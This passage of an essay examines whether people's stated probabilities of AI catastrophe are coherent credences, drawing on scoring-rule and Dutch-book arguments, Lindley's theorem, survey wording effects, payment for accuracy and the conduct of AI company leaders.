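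Predd and colleagues give a reason to reject plain distance that doesn't depend on the fact that it favours incoherent figures, an objection that a critic of probabilism might call circular. Suppose your credence in some event is 0.6. Under the Brier penalty, you expect a penalty of 0.24 if you say 60% and 0.2425 if you say 65%. Under plain distance, you expect 0.48 if you say 60% and 0.47 if you say 65%, and the lowest expected penalty, 0.4, comes from saying 100%. A penalty is *proper* if people with coherent credences always expect to do best by stating exactly those credences. Plain distance is improper, so someone who cared about accuracy in that sense would have to move from 60% to certainty without any new evidence.

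The theorem holds for every proper penalty that varies smoothly with the figure, so the argument doesn't require squared penalties. Predd and colleagues add up the penalties for the separate figures, but *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss 2021) extends their result to penalties that are not sums.

The philosopher John Norton objects in his chapter *Scoring rules* that changing the exponent in the Brier penalty from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 undoes the original proof. In the example of the three futures, with an exponent of 2.01, a person who gives each future 1/3 would have a lower penalty, whichever came about, if she gave each 33.5%, for a total of 100.5%. With an exponent of 3, the best equal figures are 41.4% each, for a total of 124%. Nothing in the everyday idea of accuracy favours 2 over 2.01, so Norton suspects that people choose the penalty because it yields the laws of probability.

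A defender can reply that an exponent of 2 is favoured because it makes the penalty proper. With an exponent of 2.01, someone with perfectly good credences would expect a lower penalty from different ones, and so would be led to change them for no reason. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, thinks that this reply won't move someone who already rejects probabilism. She believes that some incoherent credences are reasonable, so if reasonable credences should not give their holder a reason to replace them, she will expect the same of her incoherent ones. But the theorem shows that some coherent credences score better than hers whatever happens, which does give her a reason to replace them. She can conclude that something is wrong with the penalty, or with scoring credences at all. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, "but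 not very much".

He also describes how such a person could make decisions without accepting a Dutch book. She values a package of bets as a whole instead of adding up the values of its parts. A person who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain values a $1 ticket on either at 60 cents. But the two tickets together pay exactly $1 in any weather, so she values the pair at $1 and refuses to pay $1.20 for it.

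This is a fairly good defence of the rain figures, but it doesn't help the hypothetical speaker. Pruss shows that the method never ranks a package above one that pays more whatever happens, as long as the person never gives a narrower event a higher credence than a wider one. The speaker breaks that condition by giving 20% to "A and D" and 10% to D. The method values a ticket that pays $1 if A and D happen at 20 cents. It values a ticket that pays $1.05 if D happens, and 5 cents otherwise, at only 15 cents, even though the second ticket pays more in every outcome.

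With Norton's exponents too, a 20% and a 10% of this kind score worse than 15% for both. If A and D both happen, or there is no catastrophe, the two figures have the same target. For any exponent above 1, two equal errors then get a smaller total penalty than a larger and a smaller error with the same sum. If D happens without A, moving to 15% brings each figure closer to its own target. This holds whether the exponent is 1.5, 1.99, 2.01 or 3. The exponent matters much more for the rule that the probabilities of separate events add up, as the example of the three futures shows.

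The speaker never stated the 20% figure. It comes from multiplying the figures she did state, using a rule for probabilities. If her figures are something else, she may not be committed to 20%.

### Lindley's theorem

The British statistician Dennis Lindley asked in 1982 what happens if people state their uncertainty on any scale they like and then receive penalties for being far from the truth. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, set out his conditions:

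- The same penalty function applies to every figure.
- The function is smooth. It is lowest at one value for events that happen and at a smaller value for events that don't, and it rises on either side of each.
- The penalties for separate figures add up.
- A conditional figure gets no penalty if its condition fails.

Lindley's result doesn't require a proper penalty or a scale from 0 to 1. It shows that if no rival set of figures does better whatever happens, a fixed formula that depends only on the penalty function converts the figures into coherent probabilities, meaning ones that obey the usual rules. If the formula always converts higher figures into higher probabilities, the converse also holds, so figures that convert into coherent probabilities have no rival that does better whatever happens.

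An exponent of 1.5 shows what this means for the hypothetical speaker. A person with a credence of 25% who receives penalties of this kind expects to do best by saying 10%. The formula that recovers the credence from a stated figure *x* is:

credence = √x ÷ (√x + √(1 − x))

It turns the speaker's 50%, 40% and 10% into 50%, 45% and 25%, which are coherent because 50% of 45% is 22.5%, less than 25%. If an exponent of 1.5 were the right measure of accuracy, nobody could fault her figures on grounds of accuracy. But she would then be 25% confident of catastrophe while saying 10%, and a listener who took the 10% for her credence would underestimate how worried she is.

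So changing the penalty doesn't free her from the rules of probability. Her figures can be converted into probabilities, and the rules apply to the converted figures. Lindley called this the inevitability of probability. In a conference talk, Lindley (1990) said that the rules for combining uncertainties "cannot be left to whim or fancy".

The theorem is weaker than that sounds, because it depends on every one of its conditions. Goodman and colleagues show that if the penalties combine in some way other than addition, figures can have no better rival and still not be convertible into probabilities. Pruss's 2021 result doesn't contradict this, since he keeps the requirement that the penalty be proper. Lindley also thought he had ruled out several alternatives to probability, including measures from fuzzy logic, which deals in degrees of truth. Goodman and colleagues reply that large classes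 of these measures pass his test, so a measure can look quite unlike a probability and still be convertible into one. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, finds a similar pattern in several non-classical logics, where credences can have no better rival only if their converted values have the structure of probabilities.

Many AI risk figures that voice concern fail a more basic condition, which is that the speaker chooses figures to keep some penalty for inaccuracy low. A campaigner who picks 40% because it will move an audience isn't doing this, so Lindley's theorem gives no reason to think that a formula can convert her figure into a credence.

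### Exaggerated figures

A formula may exist for some other reason, for instance because the speaker exaggerates in a regular way. What a critic can then say depends on how she does it. The hypothetical speaker's figures pass the third test if her overall credence is at least as high as the product of the other two:

| How she exaggerates | Credence in A | Credence in D if A | Credence in D | Product | Coherent? |
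|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% | No |
| Doubles every credence | 25% | 20% | 5% | 5% | Yes, just |
| Multiplies every credence by five | 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.8% | Yes |
| Multiplies only the two catastrophe credences by five | 50% | 8% | 2% | 4% | No |
| States the square root of every credence | 25% | 16% | 1% | 4% | No |

Dividing her figures by five helps because it shrinks the product of two of them by a factor of 25 but her overall figure by only a factor of five. Any common factor of two or more is enough. If she instead exaggerates by taking square roots, a credence of 1% becomes 10% and a credence of 25% becomes 50%, so small credences grow by a larger factor than big ones. Her figures are then decoded by squaring them, which leaves 10% and 20% in the same order. The same is true of any other power, so exaggeration of this form never changes the verdict.

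Multiplying every credence by five is odd, however. On that scale, certainty is 500%, and a speaker whose credence in no catastrophe is 98% would have to report it as 490%. People who exaggerate are more likely to inflate the frightening figures and report their timelines as they believe them, as in the fourth row. If the speaker does that, her figures are still incoherent.

She could be coherent if she inflated only one of the catastrophe figures. If she doubled the 40% for effect in speeches, her credences may be 50%, 20% and 10%, which just pass the coherence test. The critic who multiplied her stated figures would then be comparing an inflated number with her actual credence.

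Afterwards, a speaker whose figures don't fit can easily invent the excuse that she meant half of every figure she gave, and a critic can't refute this from the figures alone. But the excuse commits her to a p(doom) of 5%, so she ought to object if the organisers of her next talk put 10% on the poster.

Some sets of figures can't be defended this way. Suppose a man gives 30% to extinction by AI before 2040 and 20% to extinction by AI before 2050. If he exaggerates both in the same way, and never gives a lower figure for a higher credence, his credence in the earlier extinction must also be higher, which breaks the inclusion rule. He can avoid this by saying that he exaggerated the two figures differently, perhaps because 2040 sounded more urgent, but then nobody, including him, should compare them.

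### Concern as expected loss

A speaker might say that her figure measures how concerned she is and was never a credence, even an exaggerated one. Her concern could be defined as expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose she counts extinction as 100 points of loss and a permanent loss of human control, with people surviving, as 40. If her credences are 5% and 10%, her concern is 5 points for extinction and 4 for loss of control.

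Two rules of probability apply almost unchanged to figures that measure concern. Extinction and survival without control cannot both happen, so her concern about one or the other is the sum, 9 points. A wider event also scores at least as high as a narrower one, as 9 is more than 5. This second rule holds only if the figure counts losses and leaves out benefits. The arrival of human-level AI is a wider event than extinction caused by such AI, but it also includes the futures in which AI cures diseases. Someone who subtracts benefits from losses might therefore give extinction 10 points and the arrival of human-level AI 3.

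A figure that measures concern has no cap at 100%, because that cap applies to probabilities and there is no such limit on how bad something can be. A person who includes all the generations that would never be born might count extinction as 1,000 points. If her credence is 15%, her concern is 150, which breaks no rule. She would be unwise to call it 150%, or even to call a score of 60 "60%", because listeners would think she was stating a probability.

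If a figure measures concern by expected loss, readers can infer little from its size about the credence behind it. A 1% chance that all 8 billion people die and a 10% chance that 800 million die both give an expected loss of 80 million lives. Two people who both report a concern of 80 may therefore assign their catastrophes probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

The hypothetical speaker is still open to criticism if she says that her 40% and 10% were measures of concern, provided that her 50% for the timeline is a real credence. Her concern about a catastrophe, supposing that AI arrives by 2035, is 40 points, and she gives that supposition a 50% chance. Early AI alone therefore contributes 20 points to her overall concern, but she put the total at 10. This is true however bad she thinks a catastrophe would be. If she counts it as 500 points, her credences are 8% and 2%, and she is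 in the same position as the speaker who multiplies only the two catastrophe credences by five.

The accuracy argument also applies to figures of this kind, because an expected loss is an estimate of how much people will actually lose. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 points, and the speaker estimates the loss from "A and D" at 100 points and the loss from D at 50. If there is no catastrophe, the squared errors add up to 12,500. Replacing both estimates with 75 reduces the total to 11,250, and it also reduces the total if there is a catastrophe, with or without A. These are the figures from the Brier example, scaled up.

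Concern can also mean a feeling. Someone who says "I'm at 70" may only be describing how alarmed she is on a scale she made up. Her report can be true or false, but no later event can show that 70 was too high or too low, whereas a loss of 300 points would show that an estimate of 70 was too low. Feelings need not follow the inclusion rule either, though those that break it may be a poor guide to action. A person may be more frightened by the thought of an AI releasing a virus that kills everyone than by the thought that everyone will die, because she can picture the virus.

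### Attitudes that come in degrees but are not beliefs

Moral philosophers have discussed a similar problem for more than twenty years. According to non-cognitivists, a person who judges that lying is wrong mainly has an attitude closer to a desire than to a belief, such as being against lying. But people can be more or less sure that something is wrong, and if moral judgements are not beliefs, it isn't obvious what the degrees are degrees of, or why they should obey the rules of probability. Julia Staffel takes up the second question in "Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism", a 2019 paper in *Oxford Studies in Epistemology* (Staffel, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2026), where she asks whether the Dutch-book and accuracy arguments can be rebuilt for graded attitudes that are not beliefs.

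Much depends on which attitude a figure measures. Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that moral judgements vary in both certainty and importance. I can be nearly certain that something is a minor wrong, or only slightly confident that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major one. A desire has only one obvious strength, which can't represent both. Figures that express concern about AI have the same problem. A 30 might come from someone who thinks a moderate disaster is likely or from someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but extremely bad.

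Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, defends non-cognitivism against Smith. He argues that any version of the view that solves the Frege–Geach problem, which is to explain how moral words work inside longer sentences, has enough structure to handle degrees of certainty. Credal expressivists face the same problem. His own proposal uses an attitude of *being for*. To be highly certain that dodging taxes is a minor wrong is to be strongly for blaming tax dodgers a little.

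*Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* (Bykvist and Olson 2012) raises several problems for this, and three of them also bear on concern about AI.

A credence has a natural maximum, certainty, but desires don't seem to have one, because however much you want something, you can imagine wanting it more. Sepielli suggests fixing the top of the scale by analogy with probability, so that being for "blaming or not blaming" counts as 1. Bykvist and Olson object that a person would then have to be more strongly for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. They compare this with being more in favour of "being happy or not being happy" than of being happy, which is absurd. The same objection applies to concern, since nobody is maximally concerned that AI will either kill everyone or not. The rule that a logical certainty gets 100% therefore has no counterpart for concern, and without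 that rule a critic can't fault two concern figures for adding up to more than 100.

Bykvist and Olson also consider a person who becomes listless and less motivated by everything, including charity. Sepielli's account implies that she has become less certain that charity is right, and this implication seems wrong. A tired campaigner may similarly care less about AI risk in March than she did in January, while still thinking a catastrophe just as likely. If her figures fall from 60 to 30, a critic who treats them as credences will ask what she learned in February, even though she learned nothing about the risk.

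Finally, a person can have reasons for an attitude that aren't reasons to think anything is true. In their example, an evil demon threatens to torture your family unless you are for praising some practice. You might come to be for praising it, but the threat isn't evidence that the practice is right. Similarly, someone among people who worry about AI may have social reasons to be, or seem, very concerned, and those reasons aren't evidence that AI is dangerous.

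Ridge once held a theory like Sepielli's and gave it up partly because of objections of this sort. In *Normative certitude for expressivists* (2018), he holds that non-cognitivists should say whatever everyone else says about credences. On a common view, a credence consists roughly in how a person would bet, and Ridge uses "bet" broadly, to cover risking anything she cares about on something being true. A person can have such dispositions whether or not her moral judgements are beliefs. If Ridge is right, what a speaker calls her figure matters less than what she would risk on it. Someone who says that her 40% "only expresses concern", but who turns down jobs, moves house and lends money just as a person 40% confident of catastrophe would, has a credence of about 0.4.

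It is unclear how far the arguments for probabilism apply if moral judgements aren't beliefs. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, concludes that the Dutch-book and accuracy arguments by and large work for moral uncertainty, but he assumes that moral judgements are beliefs and leaves the non-cognitivist version open. The accuracy argument requires a truth that the figures can be close to, and the Dutch-book argument requires a bet that someone can win. Ridge reports a remark by James Dreier that nobody, non-cognitivist or not, can easily explain what it would be to win a bet on a basic moral claim.

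Concern about AI is easier to assess than moral disapproval. A non-cognitivist who is against lying may have no belief about the wrongness of lying for a critic to examine. But "AI will kill everyone by 2050" is an ordinary claim about the future that will turn out true or false, and a person who is alarmed about extinction usually has some view, however vague, about whether it will happen. The coherence arguments apply to that view even if they don't apply to the number she gave to express her alarm, and a critic can ask her what the view is.

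## How to tell whether a figure was meant as a probability

The easiest way to find out whether someone meant a figure as a probability is to ask them. A listener who doesn't want to rely on the speaker's word can ask follow-up questions, change the answer format, pay the speaker for accuracy, or look at what the speaker does. Researchers have tried most of these tests, usually on subjects other than AI, and each can mislead.

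### What the speaker says about the figure

A speaker's own account of a figure is often informative, though it shows what she thinks she meant by it, or what she wants others to think she meant. For example, Paul Christiano's warning that his numbers are very rough makes sense only if they are estimates.

Geoffrey Hinton's comments are harder to classify. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", and that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Someone whose own credence was 5% or 20% could say the same. A critic who wants to check whether Hinton's figures are consistent should therefore treat this one as a range.

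In his resignation post, Jacob Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but a person who wanted a warning to have an effect would say this whether or not it was true. More usefully, he wrote that executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he hears the same people express fear in private. If so, some figures given in public understate the speaker's credence. This is one man's account of private conversations, but it is a reminder that insincere figures can be too low as well as too high.

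A speaker's words can suggest less worry than the number they give. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, retells an exchange from a New York Times podcast. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI extinction. The interviewer asked whether she meant a 0% chance, and she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Karger thinks that very smart people can be bad at judging small probabilities. Alternatively, she may have used 15% to mean "low, but not nothing", in which case her words are a better guide to her view than her number. A list of people's p(doom)s would include only the number, making her look more worried than Hinton at 10%.

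### Follow-up questions

Follow-up questions show whether the speaker meant the figure as a probability. Suppose someone says 90% and a listener replies, "So one time in ten we'd be fine?" Someone who said 90% only to express concern would wave the question away. Someone speaking loosely might say, "Well, more like three in ten." Someone reporting a credence would defend the 90% or correct it. The listener can also ask when the event would happen by, whether it is more or less likely than some familiar event, and what news would change the figure.

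Big changes under questioning don't show that the original answer was insincere, though. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a given person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He gave the true figure as around 1 in 50,000. One hint had raised her estimate at least fourteenfold and made it more accurate, but that gives no reason to doubt that her first guess was sincere.

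Questioning can also create the credence it is supposed to detect. A campaigner who says 40% in a speech for effect may never have considered how likely a catastrophe is. If a listener presses her, she may work out an answer on the spot, and it may be near 40% only because she already has that number in mind. The listener then knows her current credence, but not whether she meant the figure as a probability when she gave the speech. That may be enough for a critic who wants to test whether her current figures are coherent.

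### Percentages and odds

If a speaker is reporting a settled credence, it shouldn't matter much whether they give it as a percentage or as odds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment in which the format made a very large difference.

In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) estimated the chances of catastrophes. It also surveyed 912 members of the public. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the project with the institute, describes them as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When the public answered in percentages, their median for human extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Karger first thought he could have saved effort by asking random people on the internet.

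The researchers then went back to the same people with ten examples of events whose probabilities are known, such as getting tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| How the public answered | Extinction by AI before 2100 | Extinction from any cause before 2100 |
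|---|---|---|
| As a percentage | 2% | 5% |
| As "1 in X", after ten examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |

The median for AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000. Karger's explanation is that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. Most people who use percentages use whole numbers, so someone who thinks the risk is tiny but doesn't want to say zero has few options other than 1% or 2%.

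The respondents may not have believed the 1 in 30 million figure, since the examples may have pulled their answers down. In a later survey the institute removed the lowest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number remaining. Karger says that they may be very poor at judging small probabilities, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. Any who were doing the latter were also using a figure expressively, but to show a lack of concern.

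The experiment also gave respondents a new way of answering and a list of examples at the same time. To separate the effects, researchers could show one group the rare events as percentages (about 0.0003% for lightning) and show another group only everyday events, such as rolling a five with a die, before asking it for odds.

Coherence tests would not have detected any of this. Extinction by AI is a narrower event than extinction from any cause, and it has the lower median in both rows of the table. The two medians in each row, whether given as percentages or as odds, could therefore be one person's credences. So a set of figures can be coherent and still vary by a factor of several hundred thousand with the form of the question.

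At the time of Karger's interview, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. People who have thought about the subject for years should have steadier figures. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* about the AI researchers they surveyed. Those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, so a list of rare events would be unlikely to make their answers fall sharply.

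A median can also vary widely between surveys. *The case for reducing existential risk* describes surveys in which Spencer Greenberg asked online workers for the chance of human extinction within 50 years. The median was 1 in 10 million in his first survey and higher in all three replications, the highest being 1 in 100. Even in the replication with the highest median, 39% of respondents put the chance below 1 in 10,000.

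### All tasks and all occupations

Expert answers about AI timelines also depend on the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

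This seems backwards, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so a person who held both forecasts would break the inclusion rule.

The two dates come from different people, however. Grace and colleagues split their respondents at random between questions, and the forecast for tasks used answers from 1,714 people, while the one for occupations used answers from 774. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, likewise reports that most participants received the question about tasks and a subset the one about occupations. AI Impacts also describes putting the question about tasks to "some participants". These surveys therefore don't show that AI researchers hold incoherent timelines.

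The gap must mean that many respondents' answers depended on the wording. The combined forecast averages the individual ones, so if each researcher thought all occupations at least as likely as all tasks by any given date, the averages would have the same order. Random groups this large should come close to reproducing that order.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents expected all occupations to be automated later than all tasks. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have considered physical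 work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks.

Respondents may also have taken the question about occupations to be about when firms would adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets the forecast this way, as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," but if experts writing about the survey can miss it, respondents could too.

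The gap has shrunk to 56 years in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the 1,580 respondents included in the analysis gave 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

Less noticeable changes in how a question is asked also affect the answers. Half of the 2023 respondents received fixed dates and gave probabilities, and the other half received fixed probabilities and gave dates. Those who gave dates put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

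The wording affected the figures for catastrophe too. Respondents asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Those asked for the probability that *human inability to control* future AI would cause the same outcome gave a median of 10%, although that event is narrower. Again, different people answered each question, so no one's answers need be incoherent. A likely explanation is that the second question describes how the catastrophe happens, which makes it easier to imagine.

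None of this suggests that the researchers were insincere. They answered anonymously and had little to gain from exaggerating in a forecast of when machines will be able to drive trucks. Sensitivity to wording shows that a person had no precise credence before being asked, which is true of many honest people as well as those who give a number only to express concern.

### "Fifty-fifty"

Some figures are phrases rather than estimates. In "Fifty–Fifty = 50%?" (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that some of the many people who answer "50" to questions about probability are using the everyday expression "fifty-fifty". It can mean "I don't know" or "it could go either way", without any judgment that the event is as likely as heads on a coin toss. In related work, they and their colleagues found that people answered 50 less often when they marked a point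 on a scale than when they had to come up with a number themselves.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found the same habit in people interpreting somebody else's forecast. Their experiment, with 1,202 participants, presented probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. Participants were less prone to the "fifty-fifty blip", researchers' name for the surplus of 50s, when they saw numbers. A listener who hears "it's possible" and writes down 50% is attributing to the speaker a figure the speaker never gave.

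The phrase "fifty-fifty" causes trouble when a critic does arithmetic with it. Suppose a man says that superintelligence by 2040 is "fifty-fifty", that it would be 60% likely to kill everyone, and that his p(doom) by 2040 is 5%. Multiplying the first two figures gives 30%, so his figures look badly incoherent. But if "fifty-fifty" meant that he had no idea about timelines, he never gave the 50% that the multiplication needs. He should still say what he thinks about the timeline, because his other two figures imply at most an 8.3% chance of superintelligence by 2040 (5 ÷ 60), which is a strange view for someone who has no idea.

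Letting people decline to give a figure reduces the problem. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts for the risk that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it between 60% and 80%, others considered it low, and another group said that too little is known for an estimate. If the survey had required a percentage, members of that last group might well have written 50 or 10, and readers could not have told those answers from the rest.

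### Payment for accuracy

Political scientists have studied insincere answers closely because supporters of different parties give different answers to factual questions. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats each tend to say that the economy did well under their own party's presidents. Some of them may know better and answer that way to support their party. If so, paying people for correct answers should narrow the gap between the two groups' answers.

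In two experiments that John Bullock and colleagues published in 2015 as "Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics", small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55% and 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. In similar experiments published the same year as "You Cannot Be Serious", Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that incentives for accuracy cut partisan differences in reports about the economy by about half.

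Shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people a photograph of the crowd there and one of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009. They asked which photograph had more people in it, with no money at stake. Of Trump voters, 15% chose the one with fewer people, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted. The difference suggests that about one in eight Trump voters gave an answer they could see was false.

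Later studies found less pretence. Adam Berinsky (2018) tried several ways to discourage people from endorsing political rumours they didn't believe, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim, and concluded that most of those who endorsed them meant it. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) let paid respondents look up information. Many chose sources that favoured their own party and ended up with wrong answers that made it look good. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair found little sign that Republicans who called the 2020 election stolen were only pretending to believe it.

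The size of the effect probably depends on how much people care about the subject and whether they have a settled opinion. Few voters remember what unemployment did under a given president, so a small payment can easily outweigh the pleasure of cheering for their party. Payment also doesn't separate insincerity from ignorance. The people who took the money for "don't know" may have had no belief, and may otherwise have given the answer that suited their party. Someone with no settled view of AI risk might likewise give the figure that is usual among her friends. A paid respondent may also give the answer she expects the researcher to count as correct, whatever she thinks herself.

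For extinction, payment fails altogether. Imagine an institute that promises a forecaster a reward of 1 minus her Brier penalty, paid once the outcome is known. If her credence in extinction is *p* and she states the figure *x*, the reward is worth something to her only if people survive:

expected value = (1 − p) × (1 − x²)

Whatever *p* is, this is highest when *x* is 0. So a forecaster who is 90% sure of extinction should say 0%, just as she should pay nothing for a bet on it. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that users of the forecasting site Metaculus have talked, the author hopes jokingly, about doing this because nobody will receive a score if everyone is dead.

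Researchers have looked for substitutes. They could pay for forecasts about the next few years and see whether people with high p(doom)s do well. Karger and his colleagues compared the most and least worried thirds of their tournament's participants and found almost no short-run questions on which the medians differed much. The two groups disagreed mostly about later dates, so short-run results won't show who is right or who means what they say. In the same tournament, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. People may be less careful when nobody will ever check their forecasts, but somebody who thinks AI will become dangerous only in a few decades would also forecast this way.

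An institute can also pay people to predict what *other forecasters* will say, which it can check whether or not a catastrophe happens. But the resulting figure is not a probability of the event. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post about its panel of AI experts, at first reported a 23% probability that AI progress would match a "rapid" scenario. The 23% was the experts' average prediction of the share of panelists who would say, in 2030, that progress had matched that scenario. The institute later corrected the post.

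Karger hopes to learn which ways of asking produce accurate answers about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and then to ask about extinction in the same way. This might help people put "very unlikely" into numbers. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nothing in the past is similar enough to AI extinction to predict its odds. If so, even a respondent who estimates lightning deaths accurately would have only a vague opinion about AI to turn into a number.

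### What the speaker does

Conduct appeals to sceptics as evidence because it involves sacrifice. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told an interviewer that he thinks it more than 50% likely that "we don't have a decade". According to Business Today, he added, "I do not save for retirement right now", and said that he hadn't paid into his 401(k) from Google for a decade.

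The 401(k) detail is weaker evidence than it looks. A 401(k) is a retirement account that an American employer runs for its staff, and people normally can't pay into it after they leave. Soares left Google in 2014. The relevant evidence is his broader statement that he doesn't save for retirement.

Even that doesn't pin down a credence. Suppose a person has one sum of money to divide between her working life and an equally long retirement, and that extra money matters less to her the more she already has (economists often assume a logarithm). If *s* is her credence that she will live to retire, the share she should save is:

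share saved = s ÷ (1 + s)

If she is certain to retire, she saves half. With a 50% chance of retiring she saves a third, and with a 10% chance about 9%. On these assumptions, someone whose only worry was a 50% risk would save less than other people but wouldn't stop. Saving nothing suggests a much higher credence in catastrophe, which Soares probably has, since his "more than 50%" covers only the next ten years. But he may also have other resources, or expect everyone to be rich enough to manage without a pension if AI goes well. The second reason would apply equally to an optimist.

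Still, his conduct fits his figure, and someone who used the figure only to raise the alarm seems to have little reason to go without a pension for years. He mentioned his lack of a pension in public, so he may value going without one partly as a way to persuade others, as with Greg Colbourn's bet, but he bears the financial cost either way.

Most people's conduct can't show much about whether they meant a figure as a probability, because their choices don't affect the risk. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts two results from an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. In the poll, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of the respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These results don't conflict. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has just as much reason to let a chatbot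 draft her emails, because writing them herself wouldn't change humanity's chances. She may also not know what else to do.

### Leaders who keep building

The objection is stronger against the people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei's figure for things going very badly is 25%, and others in the industry give 10% or more. Axios bluntly poses the public's question of why we are racing towards a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us. A cynic would answer that the builders don't believe it, and that the figures make their product sound powerful.

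Company heads who keep building despite the risks they cite usually reply that rivals will build the technology anyway. Suppose one of them thinks the risk of catastrophe is 25% if his company stays in the race and 27% if it drops out and leaves the lead to less careful competitors. By his estimates, building lowers the risk. The reply requires only that the risk be higher if he drops out, so it works equally well for someone who thinks the risks are 2.5% and 2.7%. A company head's decision to keep building is therefore poor evidence of how high he thinks the risk is.

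The belief about rivals is broadly reasonable. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe how firms that would like people to make the decisions may have to let AI make them, because competitors that do so will be faster and cheaper. They also calculate what a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would do. If the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all, unless there is no limit to how good extra wealth can be. So a leader who says 25% and builds can't easily defend this as the best choice for the world, and has to appeal to what others will do.

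The belief about rivals is also convenient, since it justifies what a person who wants money and influence would do anyway. A leader who held it sincerely would want everyone to slow down together, and a critic can check for that. Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article reports that Amodei had called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told his staff he was open to slowing down. We would expect such statements from leaders who sincerely held the belief, although making them is much easier than slowing down.

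Surveys can ask researchers about a slowdown that would apply to rivals too. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though the questions may have differed too much for a direct comparison. A researcher who wants everyone to stop but keeps working in the meantime isn't acting inconsistently with a high p(doom). Someone who states a high figure but opposes a slowdown even for all companies at once has more to explain. They might think that the benefits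 are worth the risk, or that a slowdown would favour a reckless government, and a critic could ask which.

### Whether incoherence is itself evidence

Sincere people are not reliably coherent. So when a speaker's figures fail the coherence tests by more than rounding can explain, a critic can't safely conclude that at least one of them was never a credence.

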